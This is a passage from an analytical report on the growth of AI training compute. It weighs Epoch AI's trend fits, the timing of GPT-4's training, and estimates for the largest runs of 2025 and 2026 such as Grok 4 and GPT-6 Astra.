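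Epoch AI writes that the bend, which gives 3.3×/year, fits best when the two systems are included, but in its table and one of its notes the jump fits better by 6 BIC points, which is strong evidence on Lohn's scale. The 3.3×/year figure is therefore the least convincing of the four. Google and DeepMind's top models show the same pattern when Epoch AI analyses them separately. Their growth after January 2018 is 3.5×/year with a bend and 5.2×/year with a jump, and neither does better than a straight line in cross-validation.

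### Language models reached the frontier in 2020

Growth in training compute slowed later for language models, and for a different reason. Epoch AI fitted lines to the ten largest language models at each point from June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design used in nearly all of today's language models. Epoch AI started there because it had only 21 compute estimates for notable earlier language models.

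A single line fitted to these models gives growth of about 10×/year up to May 2024. A line with a bend fits better, by 15 BIC points, and shows growth slowing to 5.0×/year (3.1 to 7.3) after June 2020, though the bend could fall anywhere from April 2019 to December 2021. Cross-validation supports a bend more clearly here than for frontier models in general, and including one reduces the average error from 0.51 to 0.42.

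The likely reason is that language models had been catching up with the largest Go systems. OpenAI's first two GPT models each took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, a level the AlphaGo systems had passed in 2017. The first language models to reach it, Google's Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3, came out in 2020. Until then, a developer could increase a language model's training compute very quickly and still use less than another company had already used for Go. After that, training a larger language model usually took more compute than almost anyone had tried to use before.

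From 2020 onwards, most of the largest models of any kind were language models. In April 2024, Epoch AI counted 81 models above 10²³ FLOP, of which 69 were language models. The growth rates of 4.2×/year from 2018 and 5.0×/year from mid-2020 are therefore based on largely the same models in their later years, and they differ partly because of their starting dates. The interval around 5.0 is wide, so the difference isn't evidence that growth sped up again in 2020.

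The estimated growth rate for language models also depends on the shape of the trend line fitted to the data. A line with a jump in mid-2020 fits about as well as the line with a bend, and gives growth of 6.7×/year after the jump, with an interval of 3.5 to 9.3. Epoch AI chose 5×/year as its summary figure but accepted that the data were consistent with growth of up to 7×/year.

### Was there a compute overhang?

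Epoch AI suggests that the years up to 2018 were a period of "compute overhang", when machine learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available. When developers realised that larger networks gave better results, they could scale up quickly by using more of the existing chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, however, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed.

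The calculations in OpenAI's 2018 post fit the first half of this story. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five or six days in 2012. In 2016, a Google project called Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 small networks to find good designs, using 800 chips for 28 days. It used over 5,000 times as much compute as AlexNet:

- 400 times as many chips
- about 5 times as much training time
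- chips about 2.7 times as fast

Most of that growth came from adding chips, and a developer can go from two chips to 800 without building anything new. Another 400-fold increase would have taken 320,000 chips. Even reaching 10²² FLOP would have taken those 800 chips about 104 days at the utilisation OpenAI assumed.

OpenAI's account also suggests that idle hardware was only part of the explanation. From 2014 to 2016, large projects typically used 10 to 100 chips, and splitting the training data among more of them brought diminishing returns. From 2016, larger batches of data, faster connections between chips and methods such as self-play made it worthwhile to use many more. If so, developers had lacked good enough training methods as well as the confidence to scale up, and the fast growth of 2016 and 2017 came from overcoming those diminishing returns.

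The AlphaGo systems don't fit the second half of this account well, because DeepMind exceeded 10²² FLOP more than tenfold in 2017, before the slowdown began. It had access to many of Google's own chips, called TPUs. *AlphaGo Zero* estimates that even the smaller, three-day version used about 2,000 of them for self-play. Self-play is also unusually easy to spread across many chips, since separate games can run at the same time with little communication between them. So 10²² FLOP was not a firm limit, though it may have been an obstacle for most developers and methods.

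Another possible cause, listed by Sevilla and colleagues, is the chip shortage, but it began in 2020, which is too late to explain a bend around 2018. Lohn put more weight on cost and diminishing returns. Lohn calculated from OpenAI's published results that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of working solutions to a set of programming problems from about 64% to 74%. But returns diminish gradually at every scale, so they can't explain a change of pace at a particular date unless budgets were also reaching a limit. That seems unlikely in 2018, when OpenAI thought the hardware behind the largest training runs had cost less than $10 million to buy.

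Epoch AI was not confident in the overhang explanation and wrote that it lacked the information to identify the cause. The choice of baseline depends on whether this explanation is right. If developers were using up a stock of idle hardware, the growth of the 2010s was a one-time event, and no one should have expected 6.9×/year to last. If the limit was money or engineering skill, a large enough increase in investment could have restored the earlier pace.

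### Five candidate baselines

Only two of the five rates in the table below are based entirely on data from before ChatGPT, and they are the highest and the lowest. The 6.9×/year figure covers a period ending in June 2020, so it mixes the years of fastest growth with the first part of the slowdown. The 2.3×/year figure is based on only 16 models.

The three middle rates run to May 2024, so they include about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. That is nearly a quarter of the period for the two rates that start in 2018, and more than a third for the language-model rate. If growth did change in late 2022, these rates already include part of the change, and comparing later years with them will make it look smaller. The same is true of the rate for frontier language models on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, which in November 2026 was still 5×/year since 2020, with a 90% interval of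 4 to 6. A single average since 2020 can't show whether growth changed partway through.

Even so, 4.2×/year and 5.0×/year are the most useful baselines because they describe the largest models in the years closest to ChatGPT's release. A later rate of 4–5×/year would mean roughly steady growth, while 3×/year or 7×/year would suggest a change. However, the interval for language models includes 7×/year and nearly reaches 3×/year.

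The first rate in the table and its 95% interval come from Sevilla and colleagues, and the other four rates come from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis.

| Baseline, ×/year | Sample | Period | Growth if it continued for four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (1.6–2.9) | Large-scale models, by the 2022 study's rule | September 2015 to early 2022 | 28-fold |
| 3.3 (2.8–4.1) | Ten largest models, with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, line with a bend | 2018 to May 2024 | 119-fold |
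| 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | Ten largest models, without those two, line with a bend | 2018 to May 2024 | 311-fold |
| 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | Ten largest language models, line with a bend | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 625-fold |
| 6.9 (5.9–8.0) | Ten largest models, single line | 2010 to June 2020 | 2,267-fold |

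## Did growth change between 2022 and mid-2024?

Researchers have found no clear change in growth between early 2022 and mid-2024, but the data for those years are too noisy to rule out a large one. The most direct measurement gives almost the same rate as the long-run trend, but its uncertainty interval is very wide. OpenAI released GPT-4 four months after ChatGPT but finished training it about three months before ChatGPT came out, so GPT-4 is not evidence of a surge after ChatGPT's release.

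### The direct estimate

In 2024, Epoch AI fitted a separate trend line to the notable models released since its previous study, between February 2022 and May 2024. Their training compute grew 4.4×/year, compared with 4.1×/year (3.7 to 4.6) over the whole period from 2010 to May 2024. Epoch AI concluded that the trend had held.

However, the 90% confidence interval for the 4.4×/year figure runs from 1.5 to 11.8×/year. Over those 27 months, training compute could have grown from 2.5-fold to about 260-fold, with a central estimate of 28-fold. The low end would be close to a stall, while the high end would be nearly three times the long-run rate and slightly faster than OpenAI's figure for 2012 to 2017. All five candidate baselines for the frontier, from 2.3 to 6.9×/year, fall inside the interval.

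The trend may well have held, but the data are so noisy that this test could have detected only a large change. Measured growth would have had to fall below about 1.5×/year or rise above about 12×/year to differ clearly from 4.1×/year.

The interval is wide partly because the period is short and partly because notable models differ widely in training compute. Epoch AI's table of these models lists Google's language model PaLM on 4 April 2022 with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Three days later, it lists BERT-RBP, a biology model from Waseda University, with 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 18,000 times less. In the fit to all notable models since 2010, a typical model lies about 1.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of roughly 60) from the line, which is more than the line rises between February 2022 and May 2024.

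Yearly summaries of the same database show how much the result depends on what is measured. The summaries come from *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study of national competition in AI, and cover 65 notable models from 2023 and 48 from 2024.

| Training compute of notable models (FLOP) | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 4.9 × 10¹⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 12,000-fold rise |
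| Median | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 48-fold rise |
| Mean | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 3-fold rise |
| Largest | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 24% fall |

The median model used 48 times as much compute in 2024 as in 2023, while the largest model of 2024 used less than the largest of 2023. The median probably jumped because small models dropped out of the sample, since developers surely didn't scale up a typical project 48-fold in a year. The smallest model of 2024 used 12,000 times as much compute as the smallest of 2023. Small academic models can count as notable by collecting many citations, but that takes years, so recent samples probably contain too few of them. The median then rose only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025.

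The period is also poorly suited to showing any effect of ChatGPT's release, because about a third of it, more than nine months, came before the release.

### Tests for an acceleration

Because a longer record provides more data, Epoch AI also looked for a change of pace across all notable models since 2010. It compared steady exponential growth with the same three alternatives as for frontier models: a bend, a jump and ever-faster (hyperbolic) growth.

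Neither the hyperbolic curve, the bend nor the jump reliably did better than steady growth. Compared with steady growth, the BIC score was 3 points worse for the hyperbolic curve, 6 points worse for the bend and 9 points worse for the jump. The hyperbolic curve did better than steady growth in 24% of the bootstrap resamples, the bend in 42% and the jump in 46%. For frontier models, the bend and the jump had done better in every resample.

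These results don't show that growth was steady. The hyperbolic curve predicted models left out of the fit slightly more accurately than the straight line did, and a shape preferred in a quarter or nearly half of the resamples remains possible. Epoch AI wrote that it could not rule out an acceleration and left the question for later work.

The test is also poorly suited to finding a change in late 2022. The best-fitting date for both the bend and the jump is December 2018, but the intervals around that date stretch from 2013 to October 2023. Estimated growth after the bend is 5.6×/year, with an interval from 3.9 to more than 100,000×/year. The implausible upper end probably comes from resamples in which the bend falls in 2023. Epoch AI required only ten models on each side of a break, and ten models of very different sizes released within a few months can produce almost any slope.

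There is little reason to believe the fit that puts a break in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. This fit covers notable language models since 2017 and gives growth of 71×/year after the break. It scores 12 BIC points worse than steady growth, predicts left-out models less accurately, and is preferred in only 35% of the resamples. The interval for the later growth rate runs from 3.9 to 9,773×/year. No developer increased its largest runs at anything like 71×/year, so the figure probably has the same cause as the 48-fold rise in the median, which is that the sample included fewer and fewer small models.

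### Projecting forward from GPT-3

Another approach is to ignore the small models and check whether the largest runs ended up where the old trend would have put them. The largest model at the start of the decade was GPT-3, released in May 2020 and trained on about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates for the two largest models by May 2024 are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023. The implied growth rates are:

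GPT-3 to GPT-4: (2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 × 10²³)^(1 ÷ 2.8 years) ≈ 4.5×/year

GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra: (5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 × 10²³)^(1 ÷ 3.5 years) ≈ 4.3×/year

Epoch AI did the calculation in the other direction, projecting GPT-3's compute forward at 4× and 5× per year. The training compute of both models fell between the two projections. The table adds two more growth rates, 3.2× per year for notable models and 6.9× per year for frontier models, which Epoch AI measured using only models from 2010 to June 2020.

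| Growth from GPT-3 | Projected for March 2023 (FLOP) | Projected for December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2×/year | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 4×/year | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5×/year | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9×/year | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Estimate for the actual model | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) |

The close match at 4–5×/year is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI estimated that rate from data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had to choose a rate between 3.2 and 6.9×/year, and projections at those two rates differ by a factor of almost nine for March 2023 and about 15 for December 2023. Epoch AI says the projection from this range is much more uncertain but still reasonably consistent with the two models.

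The estimates for the two models are also rough. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) doesn't give the training compute, hardware or model size, which OpenAI withheld because of competition and safety. Outsiders have had to estimate GPT-4's compute from what they know about the hardware and the length of the training run. For Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI combined known hardware details with the benchmark method, which tends to overestimate the compute of newer models. Epoch marks both estimates as low-precision. If GPT-4's actual compute were a third of the estimate, growth since GPT-3 would be 3.0× per year instead of 4.5×, and if it were three times the estimate, growth would be 6.7× per year.

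An average over three years can also hide changes within them. PaLM held the record between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the growth rates between successive models are very uneven:

- from GPT-3 to PaLM (22 months), 3.1×/year
- from PaLM to GPT-4 (11 months), 9.6×/year
- from GPT-4 to Gemini Ultra (9 months), 3.3×/year

The middle rate is weak evidence of a burst of growth around ChatGPT's release. It covers less than a year, so a threefold error in GPT-4's compute estimate would change it to about 3× or 31× per year. Dating GPT-4 by its training instead of its release also removes the burst from the post-ChatGPT period.

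### Growth at individual companies

If the chatbot race had pushed particular companies to scale up faster, the change might be visible in their own models. Epoch AI fitted separate trends for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, using each company's ten largest models at each point in time. Anthropic had released too few models to include. The Google DeepMind series includes models from both Google and DeepMind from before their AI labs merged in 2023.

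| Company | Period | Growth rate, ×/year (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3 (2.5–10.2) |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9 (3.8–6.1) |
| Meta | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1 (4.8–10.1) |

All three intervals include 5×/year, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the field's overall rate also applies to single companies. The trends provide little evidence about whether growth changed after ChatGPT's release, because only the last year and a half of each comes after it. They also aren't independent of the frontier trend, since these companies' largest models make up much of the frontier sample.

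Meta's higher rate may reflect catching up with Google. Its largest language model in the spring of 2022, OPT-175B, used 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of the compute used for Google's PaLM. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three-quarters of the compute used for Google's Gemini Ultra. Meta's compute grew 7.5×/year between these two models, but much of that growth closed the gap with Google.

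#### Why the GPT series gives a higher rate

The 10.9×/year trend across the five flagship GPT models is about twice OpenAI's overall rate, but five points are too few for a reliable slope, and these five don't lie on a straight line. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-1 to GPT-4 give these steps:

- GPT-1 to GPT-2: about 106-fold in 8 months (over 700×/year)
- GPT-2 to GPT-3: about 163-fold in 15 months (53×/year)
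- GPT-3 to GPT-4: about 68-fold in 33 months (4.5×/year)

An average over such different rates doesn't match any of them, and it depends heavily on where the series starts. GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2018, about a thirtieth of what OpenAI had used the year before on a program that played the video game Dota 2. Training compute for the early GPT models therefore grew quickly because it was catching up with what the company could already afford. OpenAI's overall series starts with the Dota program instead, and grew about 6.5×/year from there to GPT-4, much closer to the fitted 5.3×/year.

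#### Why Gemini Ultra isn't a break at Google

Gemini Ultra used 20 times as much compute as PaLM and came 20 months later, so growth between the two was 6.0×/year, just inside the interval for Google DeepMind's long-run trend. At the trend's central rate of 4.9×/year, a model 20 months after PaLM would have used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for Gemini Ultra is 1.4 times that, a smaller gap than the likely error in the estimate.

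Epoch AI tested for a break in Google's growth trend and found no decisive evidence that Gemini Ultra was part of an acceleration. The best-fitting break is in January 2018, and the intervals around that date end in 2021, well before Gemini Ultra.

Even the 2018 break may not be real. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero appeared just before it, and Epoch AI has since sharply cut its estimates for both. AlphaGo Zero ranked above GPT-3 in the 2022 dataset, but Epoch AI's current table lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than 400 times less than GPT-3. Epoch AI may no longer count the compute used for self-play. If so, the two systems are no longer outliers in the frontier trend.

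### When did OpenAI train GPT-4?

GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, finished training before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives August 2022 as the month training finished, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model that same month. On a chart of release dates, GPT-4 appears as the first very large model of the ChatGPT era because it came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

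"Finished training" here must mean pre-training, because the model continued to change afterwards. Fortune (2023) reported six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use, and OpenAI drew on lessons from ChatGPT during that work. Some of GPT-4's post-training therefore happened after ChatGPT's release, but it can't account for much of the model's total training compute, since pre-training was by far the largest stage for models of that generation.

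OpenAI made the important decisions even earlier. OpenAI wrote in its March 2023 announcement that over the previous two years it had rebuilt its training software and designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which puts the start of the project around early 2021. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a first test of the new system, and OpenAI (2022) dates the end of that training to early 2022. ChatGPT is a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model, so it came out of the same build-up as GPT-4 and can't have caused that build-up.

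OpenAI also seems to have settled the size of the GPT-4 run before it was far along. Shortly after the run started, its researchers predicted the model's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, from much smaller models. OpenAI gives the formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. The researchers could use the formula to predict the final loss only if they already knew roughly how much compute the full run would use.

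The chatbot race can't have affected how much compute GPT-4 was trained with, because OpenAI fixed that amount before anyone outside the company had used ChatGPT. The race may have influenced when OpenAI released the model.

Release dates can also distort growth rates. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, and asked forecasters how a further six-month delay would affect competition between developers. With that delay, the growth rate from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have been 3.6× per year instead of 4.5×, even though the training run would have been the same.

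Dating GPT-4 to August 2022 instead raises the rate since GPT-3's release to about 6.5×/year. This is somewhat too high, because GPT-3 must also have finished training before its release. The rate from GPT-4 to Gemini Ultra falls from 3.3× to about 2×/year, which is likely too low because Gemini Ultra's December 2023 date is also a release date. With only three models and such rough estimates, neither rate is reliable by itself. But the correction moves growth from after ChatGPT's release to before it, which makes a surge in the largest runs soon after ChatGPT less likely.

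If other developers took as long as OpenAI did to prepare a new computing system, a decision in early 2023 to scale up would have affected few training runs before 2025. A company with spare chips could have reacted faster. Still, developers probably trained most models released by May 2024 on hardware planned before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

The number of very large models did change quickly. In 2024, developers announced an average of about two models a month trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. But the largest 2024 model in Clancy and Naugle's data used less compute than Gemini Ultra did in 2023.

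## How large were the biggest training runs of 2025 and 2026?

The largest training run of 2025 with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 24 times as much as GPT-4. The New York Times gave a higher figure for 2026, nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

If record training compute had kept growing 4–5× per year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.5 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. GPT-6 Astra used about a fifth to a quarter of that. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have done larger runs that outsiders can't measure.

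### Record and near-record runs since GPT-4

All the estimates in the table come from Epoch AI except the last one and the higher figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI sorts its estimates for models above 10²⁵ FLOP into high-precision, low-precision and speculative. Parekh puts GPT-6 Astra at about fifty million times GPT-1's 18 quintillion calculations, which works out to about 9 × 10²⁶.

| Released | Model (developer) | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of the estimate | New record? |
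|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Yes |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Yes |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | No |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Yes |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10²⁵, but more likely about 2 × 10²⁶ | Low-precision | No |
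| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | No |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Significant uncertainty | Probably |
| 2026, by October | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 9 × 10²⁶ | Secondhand newspaper figure | Probably |

The growth rate since GPT-4 depends heavily on the end date:

- from GPT-4 to Grok 3 (23 months), 5.0×/year
- from GPT-4 to Grok 4 (28 months), 3.9×/year
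- from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra (about 43 months), 2.9×/year

The growth rate between records is highest when someone sets a new record, then falls every month until the next one. Grok 4 came five months after Grok 3 but used only about 9% more compute, so the rate drops quickly between the first two lines. If no run larger than Grok 4 had appeared by September 2026, the record would have grown only about 2.5×/year since GPT-4.

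The growth rates also depend on the estimate of GPT-4's training compute. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the rate could be between 2.8× and 8.7× per year from GPT-4 to Grok 3, and between 2.1× and 3.9× per year from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

The jump in early 2025 came almost entirely from xAI, which increased its compute 15-fold in six months from the 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for Grok 2 in August 2024. Without xAI, the largest run in the table up to mid-2025 would be Claude Opus 4 or GPT-4.5, depending on which GPT-4.5 estimate is right, and growth since GPT-4 would be only 2.5 to 3.2× per year. AlphaGo Zero had a similar effect in the older data.

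### How reliable are the Grok estimates?

The estimate for Grok 3 uses the training time, the hardware available to xAI, and public statements by xAI and Musk. Epoch AI classifies this estimate as high-precision, which makes Grok 3 the best-documented run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The Grok 4 estimate is weaker. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled up, relying on company statements that it describes as often vague. It arrived at 246 million H100-hours, equal to 100,000 H100s running for 102 days. An error in the Grok 3 estimate would probably carry over to this one.

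A rough check with the hardware method gives a somewhat lower number. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at peak speed the 246 million chip-hours would amount to 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the 30–50% utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical, Grok 4 would come to 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 3, so it may not have set a record. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ would take 57% utilisation. However, xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the training, which doubles the chip's peak speed and would make 5 × 10²⁶ easy to reach.

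Epoch AI also put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. It got the same result from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour as from the price of the hardware and electricity. Both calculations used the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement supports the price per chip-hour but not the number of chip-hours.

The other uncertainty is how much compute went to reinforcement learning. xAI said that it used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. If the two models had equally large pre-training runs and both of Epoch AI's totals are right, reinforcement learning would account for about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 9% of Grok 4's total. If it instead used as much compute as pre-training, Grok 4's total would be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly as much as the figure for GPT-6 Astra. The tenfold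 increase is compatible with both cases, because xAI did not say how much compute it used on reinforcement learning for Grok 3.

### Which estimate for GPT-4.5 is right?

Epoch AI has published two very different accounts of the training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten days after Grok 3. Its list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently estimated from benchmark scores. But *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) treats the model as much more expensive than that figure suggests. It uses $200 million for pre-training in a worked example, and a note says the cost was probably slightly below that of Grok 4, which was about $500 million.

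Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that price, $200 million would buy 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a budget close to Grok 4's would buy more than twice as much. A run of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost only about $63 million. OpenAI may have paid more per FLOP because it trained GPT-4.5 earlier, but even at double the price, $200 million would buy 10²⁶ FLOP.

Two other clues suggest that GPT-4.5 used more than the 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP given in Epoch AI's list. OpenAI has historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each full GPT generation, so the half generation from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would mean about 10-fold, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. And when Epoch AI explains its guess for Claude Opus 4 in the same list, it groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model, which would be strange if GPT-4.5 had used a seventh of Grok 3's compute.

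The higher figure is therefore more likely, which is a little surprising because the benchmark method usually overestimates the compute used to train newer models. The likely reason is that GPT-4.5 was outside the range where the method works. The largest model in Epoch AI's accuracy test used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and near the top of an S-shaped curve, a small difference in score can correspond to a very large difference in compute.

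GPT-4.5 wasn't a record under either estimate, but OpenAI's growth rate depends on the estimate. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, its training compute grew 1.8×/year with the lower one and 3.2×/year with the higher one.

### What have developers disclosed about their 2026 models?

The most informative disclosure came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). These include some models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that many of the 2026 models took far less than 10²⁶.

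According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. So the low figure isn't the result of counting only pre-training.

This is much less growth than Anthropic had suggested. In March 2025, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note posted by Willison (2025). Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 2026 model below 10²⁶ FLOP can have used at most about three times as much.

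McCandlish's statement also casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, though it covers only models released in 2026 and so doesn't directly contradict the estimate. If Anthropic could train most of its later and better models with less than 10²⁶, Opus 4 may well belong in the lower part of Epoch AI's range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

McCandlish gave a ceiling only for "most" Claude models, so it may not apply to the largest ones. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with higher compute for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models of 2026, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5 too.

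Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to publish their pre-training loss, the measure of prediction error that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4. Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's. The charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, and one unreleased OpenAI model, dated November. Any of the four could have set a record for training compute.

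METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A large increase in pre-training compute would produce this faster decline, but so would large improvements in data or algorithms, and METR's estimate can't separate these causes.

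xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, has become harder to follow. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). In its public summary of the training content, xAI gives the amount of data in broad bands, such as more than a million hours of video. Bands that wide are no use for calculating FLOP.

### Estimates and rumours about the largest models

The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra is the only number for a 2026 model in the table, and it seems to be an outside estimate. The newspaper's series starts at 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1, the same as Epoch AI's estimate, so the newspaper may have used Epoch AI's data or methods. If it did, the series isn't an independent check on Epoch AI's estimates.

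The figure of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is at least plausible. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to train "GPT-6" with more compute than GPT-4.5, after GPT-5 had used less. The figure is more than four times the higher estimate for GPT-4.5. It would mean that training compute grew only 43-fold in the two generations since GPT-4, compared with 10,000-fold at the old rate of 100-fold per generation.

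Rumours about model size are less useful, because parameter count alone doesn't determine training compute. 新智元's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* repeated a claim that GPT-6 Astra has 10 trillion parameters, and that a larger model called Doug would follow towards the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra does have 10 trillion parameters and activates 3% of them for each token, about the same share as Trinity Large, training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it activates 10% and was trained on 150 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

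Grok 5's training compute can't be calculated either, because xAI has published nothing to calculate it from. *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), a post on the blog of the AI vendor CometAPI, reports that Musk has spoken of about 6 trillion parameters and that a SpaceX filing names the company's Colossus 2 data centre as the training site. Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data centre, so Grok 5 is an obvious candidate for the next record. In August 2026 the model was still unreleased, with a launch planned before the end of the year.

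None of these figures covers Google's Gemini 4. Epoch AI's list, which dates from mid-2025, includes Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro but has no compute figure for either. The Chinese models in that list, from ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, range from 1.1 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of Grok 3's compute. They are too old to be good evidence of how much compute the largest Chinese open models of 2026 used.

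### Is Grok 4 still the largest known run?

Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest known training run, although a summary file by Epoch AI still lists it as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That entry may be out of date, as the file's entry on data centres is. The file lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI data centre, with the capacity of about 700,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard lists Colossus 2, with 1.5 million.

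If the figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the record for training compute grew 1.8-fold in the roughly 15 months after Grok 4, or about 1.6×/year. At 4–5×/year, it would have reached 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2025, most of a year before GPT-6 Astra.

Starting from Grok 4 also gives the smallest shortfall, because Grok 4 was hardly larger than Grok 3. The table shows how large the record training run would have been in December 2026 from three starting points.

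| Starting point | At 4×/year (FLOP) | At 5×/year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 8.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 8.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |

Even the lowest of these is almost four times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. A secondhand estimate could be off by that much, but only an error in the right direction would close the gap.

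Runs on the trend line would also have been hard to fit into one data centre for most of 2026. In December 2025, the largest site could do more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size per month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). That is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, so GPT-6 Astra would have taken about two months there, and a run of 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP about eight.

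By November 2026 this was no longer much of an obstacle. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could do about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. But SpaceXAI rents part of the site to Anthropic, and a 90-day run that started in November would finish in 2027. A trend-sized run was therefore difficult in 2026, but it can't be ruled out, because developers can also split a run between sites.

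The small number of very large models also suggests slower growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, assuming the largest run kept growing 4.6×/year. A conservative scenario gave about 10 and an aggressive one about 80. Only five models in the table above reach 10²⁶ FLOP, even counting the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 and the higher estimate for GPT-4.5.

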